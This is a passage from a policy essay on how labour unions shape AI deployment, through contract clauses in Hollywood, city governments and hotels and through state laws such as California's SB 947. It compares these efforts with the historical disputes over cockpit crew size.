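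By the late 1960s the FAA had dropped the weight rule and approved two new jets, the DC-9 and the Boeing 737, for two pilots. ALPA's members disagreed about whether two were enough. *Flying the Line Vol. 2*, the union's own history, recounts that Delta's pilots agreed to fly the DC-9 with two people, and that after a year only two of the 75 pilots flying it thought it needed a third. United's pilots wanted three people in every 737. Their leader expected many junior pilots to lose work when the 737 replaced the larger 727 on many routes. Both groups cared about safety, but the threat to jobs explains their disagreement better than any known difference in danger between the two aircraft.

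A third crew member provides both an extra pair of eyes and an extra job, so a union can sincerely demand one for both reasons. A financial motive therefore doesn't show that the union's safety argument is wrong. The same is true when a union demands a human driver in a self-driving lorry.

### How the 1981 task force tested the claim

In 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, to fly with two pilots. ALPA, the pilots' union, threatened a national stoppage but called it off in a deal that led President Reagan to appoint a task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. J. J. O'Donnell, ALPA's president at the time, admitted ten years later that the threatened stoppage "was about self-interest", although it also concerned several other grievances.

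The task force had three members: a former head of the FAA, a NASA test pilot and an Air Force general. They held ten days of hearings, flew as observers in cockpits and hired experts with no stake in the outcome. In their *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) asked whether a third person in the cockpit would make flying safer, and refused to decide the question by motive. They thought it equally mistaken to suppose that the union cared only about jobs or that airlines and manufacturers cared only about profit.

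ALPA argued that two pilots could become overloaded in bad weather or heavy traffic, that a third could look out for other aircraft, and that one pilot might fall ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had reduced the work and that a third person with little to do could become bored and distract the others.

McLucas and colleagues found faults in both sides' statistics. Boeing claimed that aircraft with two-person crews were safer, but in most of its crew-related accidents there was no sign that crew size had mattered. ALPA reached the opposite result partly by including older propeller aircraft, which had more accidents, in the two-person group. The task force therefore made its own comparison, using 230 accidents on scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980.

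| Accident rate | Two crew members | Three crew members |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the gap in the first row was statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. The third crew member looks more useful if crew-related accidents are counted per flight hour rather than per departure, because flights with three crew members were about twice as long on average. McLucas and colleagues preferred the rate per departure because most accidents happen near airports.

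Some evidence supported the union's case for a crew of three. Crews of two seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude more often, although these reports were voluntary. In near misses where a crew of three saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member saw it first in 37% of cases. But that is close to the one third expected if all three looked equally hard, and it doesn't show how often the two pilots alone would have seen the aircraft in time.

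The task force concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". The statistics alone cannot support the second conclusion. Only 74 of the accidents were crew-related, so the analysis could have missed a modest benefit from a third person. The task force also relied on flight tests and on its judgement that other measures would address the same dangers better. For example, if calls from the cabin distract pilots, an airline can stop the calls without paying for another crew member.

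Considering remedies other than a third seat helped to separate the question of safety from the question of jobs. McLucas and colleagues rejected the third seat but accepted many of the union's other concerns. They recommended better collision-avoidance systems, a role for ordinary airline pilots in approving new aircraft, and stronger protection for crews who report mistakes. *Flying the Line Vol. 2* treats the verdict as a foregone conclusion and these gains as cosmetic, but they may have done more for safety than the third seat would have.

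### The dispute over flying with one pilot

Pilots' unions are now defending the practice of keeping two pilots in the cockpit. Under a proposal called extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would sleep during the cruise on a long flight while the other flew alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began studying the idea after the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault approached it, according to ALPA's *European Regulators Prepare for Reduced Crew Operations* (2024). Supporters argue that it could reduce fatigue, as Francis acknowledges in the ALPA article *RCO Update* (2025). It could also let airlines cover some long flights with fewer pilots.

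The unions again argue for both safety and jobs. *Safety Starts With 2*, from the ITF, an international federation of transport unions, warns that passengers would lose a safety net and that smaller crews would lead to "automation-driven de-staffing across aviation". However, some critics have no pilots' jobs to protect. *Aeromedical Concerns With Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025), written by specialists in aviation medicine, treats the second pilot as one of the main safeguards that the proposal would weaken.

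Removing the second pilot is also a bigger step than removing the third. If one of two pilots has a heart attack, the other can land the aircraft. If a pilot alone at the controls has one, the aircraft depends on automation or on a colleague waking up and taking over in time.

In June 2025 EASA published a study it had commissioned from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that the international pilots' federation took this as scientific support for its concerns. That goes a little too far, because failing to show that two arrangements are equally safe does not show that one is more dangerous.

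The result still favoured the unions because the manufacturers had to prove their case, so weak evidence counted against them. EASA's *ToR RMT.0739*, which sets the terms for any new rule, requires the proposed operations to be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. In 1981 weak evidence hurt the union's case instead, because the two-person crew already had FAA approval and more than 14 years of experience behind it.

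EASA had postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 before it published the study (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Nobody has measured how much the unions' campaign contributed to the delay, and the technical problems might have caused it anyway. ALPA, which represents more than 80,000 pilots, still listed two-pilot crews among its priorities in October 2026, according to AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In*.

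### Who bears the danger

Miners face the danger they bargain over. If a safety committee closes part of a mine, its members may lose wages, but they are also the people a roof fall would kill. The history of black lung suggests how much this matters, since union officials ignored the disease for decades, while the miners who breathed the dust went on strike over it. Pilots bargain partly for their passengers, but they would die in the same crash.

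Some harms from deployed AI fall on workers, as the harms of coal mining did. When software sets dangerous quotas in a warehouse, the workers there suffer the injuries, so their union has a direct reason to demand a safer system. But in a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, nearly all the victims would be people who never worked for the company that built the AI. They take no part in bargaining between the company and its staff's union, and the union has no legal duty to represent them.

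One reply is that if AI killed everyone, AI staff and their families would die too. This gives staff a selfish reason to care about safety, one that no bonus could outweigh if they thought the catastrophe likely. McLucas and colleagues made a similar point about airline executives, who fly as passengers along with their families.

Employees have much less personal reason to support a safety measure if they think the catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a measure would cost each of a company's 5,000 employees $10,000 in lost pay and lower the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If an employee would pay $1,000 to remove a 0.01% risk to her own life, and the same for each of three relatives, the measure is worth $4,000 to her. That is less than she would lose, so she may vote against it. But with eight billion people at risk, the measure would save 800,000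 lives on average for a total of $50 million, or about $63 per life. In a smaller catastrophe, such as an engineered disease that kills millions, the employee's own risk would be lower still.

Sharing a danger also doesn't make people agree on how large it is. In 1981 pilots and executives flew on the same aircraft and had accident records to consult, but they still disagreed about whether cockpits needed a third crew member. There are no such records for AI catastrophes, so an employee who wants to keep working on a model can more easily believe that it is safe.

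A mine committee also controls the source of the danger in a way that AI staff would not. Once the committee has emptied a section of the mine, a roof fall there cannot kill anyone. If the staff of one AI company stopped a dangerous project, similar projects elsewhere would still endanger them and their families.

Employees can act for people outside their workplace, and some AI researchers have organised to do so. But a union of these researchers would have to rely more on its members' concern for strangers than the miners' union did.

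## Union contracts that limit AI: Hollywood and public employers

Employers that sign contract clauses on AI seldom make the AI they use. Most are film studios, hotels, cities and other organisations that buy it from technology companies. A contract binds only the employer that signs it, so it can stop a city from dismissing a clerk on a program's recommendation, but it puts no duty on the company that wrote the program. A miners' safety committee, by contrast, could close a dangerous section of a mine because the mine's operator had signed the union's contract. Contracts also generally cover only the staff the union represents, and they eventually expire.

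### The strikes of 2023

The best-known AI clauses came out of two strikes in Hollywood. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the film and television writers' union, stopped work on 2 May 2023, and the actors of SAG-AFTRA followed on 14 July. Studios can keep filming finished scripts for a while during a writers' strike, but they can film very little without actors, so most scripted production in the United States stopped. Writers could return to work on 27 September, according to DLA Piper (2023), after 148 days. SAG-AFTRA suspended its strike on 9 November, after 118 days.

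Both unions went on strike over pay and streaming income as well as AI, but the strike is probably why the writers won their AI terms. The WGA says the studios had rejected its AI proposal before the strike and offered yearly meetings about technology instead. If that is accurate, p₁ (the amount by which a campaign raises the chance of a rule) was large.

The writers' contract prevents studios from treating AI-written text as a writer's work or as source material. A writer who adapts an existing story usually earns less, and gets a lesser credit, than one who writes an original story, so without this rule a studio could have generated a rough story with AI and hired a writer to adapt it at the lower rate. A studio must also tell writers when material it gives them came from AI, and it can't make them use AI.

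Actors were more worried about digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a performer's face, body or voice. SAG-AFTRA won a rule that studios must get informed consent and pay when they create or use one, even if the performer is dead. A studio also needs an actor's consent before using the actor's name and features in an AI prompt to generate a character with a recognisable feature of theirs, such as their eyes or mouth. If the character resembles nobody in particular, the studio only has to notify the union and bargain with it.

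The writers' contract left open whether studios could use scripts to train AI. The WGA kept the right to argue that such training was unlawful, but the studios didn't agree that it was.

### What changed in 2026

Neither union went on strike when these contracts ran out in 2026. The writers reached a deal after less than a month of talks, according to KPBS's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026). The actors settled on 2 May, and 91.4% of those voting approved the deal, Screen Daily reported. Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three, so the unions will probably have no chance to strike over AI until 2030, by which time AI systems may be able to do much more.

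Writers gained little on AI. The WGA's summary of the contract lists only one new AI term, which requires a studio to give written notice if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but the studio doesn't have to pay anything. The guild's priority was its health fund, and it expects the fund to receive at least $321 million more over the four years. Members who want stronger AI terms have to compete with others who want cheaper health insurance.

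Actors gained more. The table draws on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| AI character that resembles no real person, called a "synthetic" | Notify the union and bargain | Also show "significant additional value" before using one in a human role |
| Altering a performance with a replica | No new consent if the change stays within what was "scripted" | Only a script the actor had received by the last day of filming the scene counts |
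| Using a replica that someone else made | Consent needed; pay open to negotiation | Consent needed; at least the daily minimum rate, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Using replicas during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
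| Licensing performances to train AI | No duty to notify | Written notice, and talks if the union asks |

The ban on using replicas during a strike protects the union's leverage, because a studio can't finish a series with copies of its striking cast. The ban doesn't cover synthetics, which have to meet the separate test of added value.

Producers agreed only that they "do not intend" to use synthetics in human roles without significant added value, which sounds weak. But the union can take a violation to arbitration, and the damages need not stop at what a human actor would have earned. Suppose a role pays $10,000, a synthetic costs $1,000, and the union wins half of the cases it brings. If damages were limited to the actor's pay, breaking the rule would cost the studio $6,000 on average ($1,000 + 0.5 × $10,000), so it would still save money. If an arbitrator could award $30,000, the average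 cost would rise to $16,000. (All these figures are illustrative.)

SAG-AFTRA's leaders argue that this threat will limit synthetics to a few unusual cases, according to RedShark News. Whether it does depends on how arbitrators interpret "significant additional value". A studio might argue that a cheap synthetic crowd freed money for better effects and so improved the film. The union would reply that, on that reading, almost any saving could pass the test.

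### Oakland and its neighbours

Public employees in California pursued similar terms. In Oakland, IFPTE Local 21, which represents many of the city's professional and technical staff, announced on 22 October 2026 that 94.1% of voting members had authorised a strike. According to Newmoney, the union wanted a guarantee that nobody would lose their job or face discipline because of AI. It also asked for notice before the city introduced new technology, an explanation of how it worked, and a right to bargain over its use. Russell (2026) reported in *More than 1,000 Oakland city workers could strike Nov. 5* that the union then called a one-day strike.

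The city reached a tentative three-year deal with the union on 30 October, six days before the planned strike. Newmoney reports that the union put off the strike, and that the city must offer retraining or other duties to workers whose jobs are at risk from automation instead of laying them off.

*In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/1/2026* (Yassin, 2026) emphasises money. The city reportedly began by offering no cost-of-living raises and asking staff to pay more towards pensions and health care. It later dropped that request and agreed to raises of 2.5%, 2.5% and 4%. Yassin also notes that the city settled only after the unions had authorised strikes. The threat therefore probably helped, but members were voting on the whole dispute, so the 94.1% vote doesn't show how many would have struck over AI. Retraining may also have been easy to promise, because it costs the city nothing until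 the city automates somebody's job.

San José reached a tentative deal in a similar dispute that autumn. The deal bars the city from hiring, firing, promoting or disciplining staff based solely on the output of AI software, according to World Journal's *聖荷西市公務員工會 暫緩罷工危機*. The two unions involved represent more than half of the city's nearly 8,000 employees.

The city had already accepted much of the principle. The City of San José's *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16* (2026) pointed out in April that its own AI policy prohibited emotion analysis and fully automated decisions that seriously affect people's rights without meaningful oversight. The new clause may therefore change little in practice, which would make p₂ low. It still gives staff some protection, because a city can normally rewrite its own policy but can't drop a contract term without negotiating.

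About 6,000 San Francisco teachers won limits on AI after a four-day strike in February 2026. Their main demand was fully funded family health care, according to Truthout's *San Francisco Teachers Win Big, Ending City's First Educator Strike in Decades* (2026). Brown (2026) notes in *SF Educators Win Protections Against AI, but Tech Expansion Continues* that AI is still spreading in the city's schools.

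### Ontario's arbitrators refuse advance notice

Hospital workers in Ontario could not threaten to strike, because provincial law forbids them to stop work. If talks fail, a panel of arbitrators sets the contract terms that the two sides could not agree on. This is called interest arbitration, to distinguish it from grievance arbitration.

On 17 August 2026 a three-member board chaired by Colin Johnston set terms for 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals. Their union, OPSEU, had asked hospitals to give notice whenever they anticipated using AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that the board refused, partly because it thought the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI.

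The board also thought the duty would be too burdensome. According to Global News, the board reasoned that AI is "ubiquitous" in high-tech equipment and that outside companies often guard it as intellectual property, so hospitals would find it "nearly impossible" to give notice of every anticipated use.

The point about ubiquity is a good one. If software in scanners, phones and spreadsheets all counts as AI, a union could receive hundreds of notices that have nothing to do with its members' jobs. The point about intellectual property is weaker, because a hospital can announce that it plans to use a program without revealing how the program works. But the hospital can't explain the program if the supplier won't tell it how the program works. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that dependence on proprietary systems can limit what both employers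 and workers' representatives can inspect.

OPSEU might have done better with a narrower request, such as notice of AI that schedules, rates, monitors or replaces staff. But an arbitrator was unlikely to grant any new clause. Ontario's interest arbitrators generally try to reproduce what the two sides would have agreed in free bargaining, so they are reluctant to impose terms that few employers have accepted voluntarily.

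### The notice that Yale's unions say they never got

Employers may not give the notice that a contract requires. Yale University's clerical, technical and service unions say the section on technological change in their agreement entitles staff to 90 days' notice. In a report called "Artificial University", they accused Yale of introducing an AI tool named Clarity without that notice, according to Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI*.

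Connecticut Public's account gives the unions' case but no reply from the university, and the unions published their report during a contract fight, when they stood to gain from looking wronged. Yale could argue that an optional writing aid isn't the kind of technological change the section covers. The workers' testimony would help the unions answer that. A library assistant said AI tools competed directly with her work, and an assistant in the physics department said the tools wrote "word salad" emails and often doubled the work. Some staff also complained of pressure to adopt tools that Yale had presented as optional during trials.

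Even if the unions are right, a late remedy may not help much. An arbitrator could order the university to bargain or to compensate anyone who lost pay. But by then departments may have reorganised their work around the tool, and it would be hard to put staff in the position they would have had if the university had consulted them first.

### How hotel workers enforce their clauses

UNITE HERE, which represents hotel and casino workers in North America, has one of the more developed sets of technology clauses. Harrison (2026), in *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win*, describes how, when contracts covering nearly 100,000 hotel workers expired in 2018, the union demanded a permanent procedure for handling new technology because it couldn't predict which machines would come next. Management must give up to six months' notice of new technology, explain what it does,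 and negotiate before using it, even mid-contract. Workers who lose their jobs have a right to severance pay and recall.

These contracts suggest that the Ontario board was too quick to treat broad notice requirements as unworkable. They cover robots, software, apps and AI, but only when the technology replaces or transforms work. A hotel doesn't have to find out whether a new lift contains AI if the lift doesn't change anyone's job. The hotels did resist these terms, and technology was among the last issues settled in a Marriott strike that lasted more than 100 days.

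One union used such rights after casinos installed automatic drink dispensers. Cocktail servers recorded the bartending work they still had to do. Their evidence won the largest arbitration awards in the union's history, and the machines stopped being profitable for the casinos. Harrison writes for a labour-movement publication and relies on the union's report, so the examples are probably among the union's best.

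The table sets out the main types of clause that unions have won or demanded. Unions enforce most of them through the grievance procedure.

| Clause | Example | What the union can challenge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yale's 90 days, as the unions read it | A tool introduced without warning | The employer can still go ahead |
| Bargaining before use | UNITE HERE's hotel contracts | A tool introduced before talks | Talks may end without agreement |
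| Human decision | San José | A dismissal based on software alone | A manager may approve whatever the software recommends |
| Retraining instead of layoff | Oakland | A layoff | The employer can leave vacancies unfilled |
| Limits on monitoring | A ban on emotion recognition, which the Canadian union CUPE demands | Discipline that uses the banned data | Workers may not know what software records |
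| Consent | Actors' digital replicas | A replica used without permission | An actor who needs the job may not dare to refuse |
| Veto | Driverless vehicles at the transit authority in Columbus, Ohio | Any use the union hasn't approved | Few employers will agree to it |

A clause that bans decisions by software "alone" is easy to satisfy with a token human review. Suppose a program flags 200 employees for discipline and a manager spends 30 seconds on each before signing. A person has formally made every decision, but the result is almost the same as if the program had. A stronger clause would require the employer to give the worker the program's reasons and the manager to check the facts independently. CUPE's bargaining guide calls for a full explanation of any AI decision about a worker and for employers to keep AI out of discipline altogether. It also advises local branches that no single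 "AI clause" can protect them, so they should build up protection over several rounds of bargaining.

Some breaches are also hard to detect. A writer who receives a two-page outline usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it, so enforcing the duty to disclose depends heavily on the studio's honesty or on a colleague reporting the breach. Actors have much better evidence when their faces appear in scenes they never filmed.

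### How many workers the clauses cover

UNITE HERE's technology rights covered about a quarter of its members at the end of 2019 and roughly two-thirds by September 2026, according to Harrison. This is fast growth for contracts that are renewed only every few years, but UNITE HERE is unusual. Union contracts of every kind covered only about 11% of US employees in 2024, so AI clauses must cover a smaller share.

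Collective agreements cover far more workers in much of western Europe, where they often apply to whole industries, but those agreements don't necessarily mention AI. Counting unions that demand AI clauses would also overstate how many workers are covered by one. OPSEU told Global News that it was raising AI at nearly every bargaining table in Ontario, but a demand may produce nothing, as the hospital award shows.

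### Whether the clauses reduce harm to workers

A contract clause could plausibly prevent injuries among hotel housekeepers, who push heavy carts over carpet and have the worst injury record in their industry. According to Harrison, one app assigned them rooms one at a time and moved VIP rooms to the front of the queue, so they had to push the carts back and forth along corridors. Workers in Las Vegas collected their own data and won back the right to plan their routes. Shorter routes should mean less strain, but the union's account gives no injury rates from before and after the change, so the estimate of p₃, the chance that changed conduct lowers the risk, is based on common sense here.

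The effect of the AI clauses on job losses is even harder to measure. The WGA's summary describes an industry contraction that has reduced the number of writing jobs. If employment had fallen less than expected since 2023, the clauses might be part of the reason, but so might a change in streaming budgets or a lack of AI systems good enough to replace a writer. A fair test would compare similar productions with and without the clauses, which is difficult because the union contract covers nearly all the major studios.

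Protecting union members can also shift harm to other people. A city that is barred from laying off clerks can stop hiring new ones, so automation instead hurts young people looking for their first job. A studio that finds the actors' rules expensive may make some programmes with non-union performers, who have no right to arbitration. These harms belong in h, the new harm that counts against a campaign. The clauses may still do more good than harm, since retraining people who would otherwise be unemployed has a clear benefit.

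### Whether the clauses reach AI developers

Employers that must bargain before installing software may prefer products their staff will accept. UNITE HERE works directly with some technology developers for this reason. This pressure could change a scheduling app whose main customers are unionised hotels. It is unlikely to change how a frontier developer tests a general-purpose model, because unionised hotels and city halls are a small part of that developer's market, and their contracts don't cover how the model behaves when tested for biological weapons risks.

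Training data connects performers and writers more directly to AI developers. SAG-AFTRA says its 2025 contract for advertisements bars companies from using performers' data to train AI without consent. The 2026 film and television contract is weaker. It requires a producer to notify the union only when an unaffiliated company pays to use performances to train a commercial AI system open to the public. This clause does not cover a studio that trains its own model or gives footage to a sister company.

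A union can't file a grievance against a developer that copies films from the internet without a licence, because the developer hasn't signed the union's contract. The copyright owner, usually the studio, would have to sue for infringement. Stronger rules on training data could raise performers' income and perhaps reduce imitation of their work. They would do little about catastrophic AI risk, because models don't learn dangerous skills, such as writing computer viruses, from television drama.

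Clauses can also be models for other rules. SAG-AFTRA has reused terms from one contract in another. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) describes a contract that protects a voice actor's replica even if it doesn't sound like the actor's natural voice. California has also enacted a union-backed law that resembles San José's ban on dismissal by software alone. A union at an AI company could in principle adapt the hotel workers' right to notice to cover new models, but US law wouldn't require the company to bargain over its products.

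The actors' 2026 contract contains one way to bind an AI developer directly. If a studio transfers ownership of a digital replica to another company, the studio remains responsible for how that company uses it unless the union approves the company's finances and the company accepts the contract's protections in writing, including arbitration. An AI company that bought a replica on those terms would have to answer to the union for its use of that replica, but not for anything else it builds.

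## Unions in state legislatures: automated management and driverless vehicles

A contract clause on AI leaves out the large majority of US workers, who have no union. A state law covers union and non-union employers alike. Without one, unions have to win protection "contract by contract, court by court", as Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, complained in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). Unions have some influence over the politicians who write such laws because their members vote and their volunteers knock on doors.

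### The AFL-CIO's state campaign

The AFL-CIO union federation set up a national task force on AI in the summer of 2025, soon after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Its chairs are Lorena Gonzalez and Chrissy Lynch, who lead the federation's California and Massachusetts branches. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* reports that the task force planned to write model bills that legislators in any state could introduce. Hall and Deardorff describe this kind of free help in their theory of lobbying.

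Gonzalez compared AI to NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement that unions blame for moving factory jobs to Mexico. Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, replied that limits on AI would slow wage growth, and that unions should ask Congress for better programmes for displaced workers.

That autumn the AFL-CIO published its principles as the Workers First Initiative on AI. They include stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and a say for workers in how companies develop the technology.

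The AFL-CIO relies heavily on polls to argue that these demands are popular. Its president, Liz Shuler, often cites a figure of 80%, which matches the share of Americans in a 2025 Gallup poll who wanted rules to protect them from AI even if the rules slow innovation. *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says* (Ryan, 2026) reports the federation's own data from May 2026, in which workers trusted unions more than either political party to push for AI policies that protect them. The Gallup result is more credible because the AFL-CIO has an interest in showing that workers trust unions, but people who want AI rules may disagree about who should review a dismissal or whether a lorry needs a driver.

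California was the most important target because a law there affects so many employers, and because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the federation's main AI bill in October 2025. Newsom was entering his last year as governor and could not run again, so California's unions had limited means of punishing him. But he was widely expected to run for president in 2028. On 4 February 2026, union leaders from Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina, some of which vote early in presidential primaries or are seeking to, joined Shuler and Gonzalez at a press conference in Sacramento.

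Local News Matters reports that Gonzalez doubted union members would canvass for a candidate who ignored what was taking their jobs. Charlie Wishman, who leads the Iowa federation, warned that Newsom would face questions about AI there. The unions planned to sponsor or support two dozen bills that year.

Newsom also had reasons to resist. California expected an $18 billion budget deficit and increasingly depended on tax revenue from AI. Meta had spent $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, its highest total ever. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that no governor had done more to protect workers from AI without killing jobs or innovation.

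### The first "No Robo Bosses" bill

The bill Newsom had vetoed was SB 7, by Democratic Senator Jerry McNerney. The bill, sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions, dealt with automated decision systems, meaning software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace a manager's judgement.

SB 7 would have barred employers from disciplining or firing anyone based on software alone. A person would have had to investigate first, and workers could have asked for the data behind the decision. Employers would also have had to tell workers before using such software for almost any employment decision, including hiring and shifts. The bill covered independent contractors as well as employees, so it would have applied when a ride-hailing app "deactivated" a driver.

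Supporters pointed to a ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers said they used AI to make important decisions about staff. A fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, said they let it decide without human input. ResumeBuilder is a commercial careers site, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Individual cases are better evidence that the software can be wrong. In one case, drivers lost bonuses because cameras in their company's delivery vans penalised them when other cars cut them off.

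The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. CalChamber (2025) warned that SB 7 would cost employers between $524 million and more than $1 billion a year. The figure came from the consultants Encina Advisors (2025), who assumed that 5% of about 5.8 million affected workers would appeal against decisions on promotions and bonuses, and that 2% of about 10.7 million would request their data. This gives roughly 290,000 appeals and 215,000 requests a year, so the estimate implies an average cost of about $1,000 to $2,100 per appeal or request.

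Nobody could know in advance how many workers would appeal, and legislators later narrowed the bill. The Chamber did not repeat the figure when it asked Newsom for a veto in September, in *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment* (2025). It argued that the definition covered even simple scheduling software, so workers would receive too many notices to find them useful, and that small businesses might not know how a supplier's program worked. Ontario's arbitrators had similar doubts about a broad duty to give notice, and a narrower definition would have addressed those doubts.

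Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. In his message, reprinted in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools. He also opposed the bill's limits on the use of customer ratings, which he thought could help employers reward good staff. He wanted to see how well new rules from the state's privacy agency worked before he signed another law.

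### What the second bill gave up

In 2026 McNerney introduced SB 947, which dropped the earlier bill's requirement of notice before use and its restrictions on customer ratings. Its opponents still included the Chamber, Uber and Lyft, as well as counties, school administrators and other public employers. Legislators narrowed it again over the summer. The table compares three versions, using the Chamber's letter, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

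| Subject | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | Required for most employment decisions | Not required | Not required |
| Firing or discipline by software alone | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Human check | Investigation | Independent investigation | Corroboration, which may use the software's own data |
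| Customer ratings | Could not be the main data for a decision | Allowed | Allowed |
| Access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy of the last 12 months | Description of the worker's data |

The Assembly passed the final version by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The unions probably made a large difference to whether California got such a law, because they sponsored both bills and kept up the pressure after the veto. Newsom had wanted to assess the privacy agency's rules first, but he signed SB 947 three months before most employers had to comply with the part of those rules on automated decisions, so new evidence about the rules can't explain his change of mind. The bill's narrower text, his presidential hopes and the public's growing dislike of AI are possible explanations. Shuler claimed that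 opponents had spent "millions of dollars" to defeat the unions' bills, but a figure for any one bill can't be confirmed from California's lobbying filings.

The changes also excluded many of the workers whom software manages most closely. Most ride-hailing and delivery drivers in California are contractors, so an app can still deactivate them without the human check that SB 947 requires for employees. The law doesn't cover bonuses, so it would not have helped the van drivers. It doesn't cover hiring either, although the committee's most striking example of bad software was a hiring tool that gave a journalist high scores for reading out a Wikipedia entry in German.

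Legislators also dropped a ban on predicting workers' behaviour. The committee had described a product that rates groups of staff on their "vulnerability" to union organising. The signed law bans employers from using software to predict *and* punish the exercise of legal rights, so they could apparently still buy such ratings if they took no action against anyone. Federal labour law might limit how they used the ratings.

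The main protection for employees is human review. If an employer "primarily" relies on software to fire or discipline someone, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must drop the software's output if it is wrong or can't be confirmed. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that software was the main basis for the decision. But the reviewer may use the same data that the software used. If a scanner wrongly records that a warehouse worker was idle for two hours, a reviewer who looks only at the scanner's log will confirm the mistake, even though asking the supervisor might reveal it.

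National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily", so employers can argue that the software was only one factor. The law partly deals with this by making the employer prove its case once someone shows that it used software for the decision. Enforcement is weaker, because the penalty is $500 per violation, less than the consultants' implied cost of handling one appeal, and workers have no separate right to sue. But public prosecutors can seek punitive damages and legal fees, so a large employer that ignored the law could pay much more.

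A union contract can replace the law if it explicitly waives it and protects workers from "algorithmic management". This gives unions something to trade in bargaining, but it could hurt their members if a weak union accepted a vague clause in return for a pay rise.

### The other workplace bills

Newsom signed several other union-backed bills in September 2026, which the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) described as the strongest AI protections in the country. One bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and another stops employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions. Others require health professionals to remain the decision-makers in clinical care, prevent the state university system from replacing its faculty with AI, and let customers reach a human representative within 15 minutes of asking.

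SB 951 may be the most useful for measuring harm. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that from January 2027, an employer that announces a mass layoff must say whether automation was a substantial cause and name the jobs affected, the tasks it is automating and the type of technology. The state will publish summaries. Researchers have had little direct evidence of how many layoffs AI causes, and these notices should give them some. But employers will decide what counts as a substantial cause, and they may prefer to blame a weak economy. The notices also won't record jobs that disappear because a company stops hiring.

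### Bills to keep a human in the vehicle

The Teamsters, who represent many lorry and delivery drivers, want laws that require a trained person in every heavy driverless vehicle. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2023 for vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that the state's motor vehicle department already had the power to write safety rules. He also asked state labour officials to study how to soften job losses. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. Another bill failed in the legislature in 2025, while the department proposed rules that would let companies test driverless lorries on public roads.

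In Massachusetts the Teamsters backed a bill that would go further by requiring a human operator in driverless cars as well. This would in effect ban driverless taxis such as Waymo's, because a company that has to pay someone to sit in each car saves nothing on labour. Tom Mari, president of the Teamsters' Boston branch, accused Waymo of trying to make "trillions of dollars by eliminating jobs". The bill's author, Senator Paul Feeney, said he wanted to keep people "safe and employed".

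New York's unions succeeded where California's Teamsters had failed, but they started from a stronger position. State law already required a driver, so the unions only had to defend existing law. From 2025, Waymo could test its cars in New York City only with a specialist behind the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside the city. Taxi drivers and the Transport Workers Union, which represents bus and subway staff, opposed the plan. Hochul withdrew it in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

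In Columbus, Ohio, the Transport Workers Union's 2024 contract with the local transit authority lets the union veto the authority's use of driverless vehicles. This protects bus drivers at one employer without legislation, but it can't stop a private robotaxi company from competing for the same passengers.

### Are driverless cars safer?

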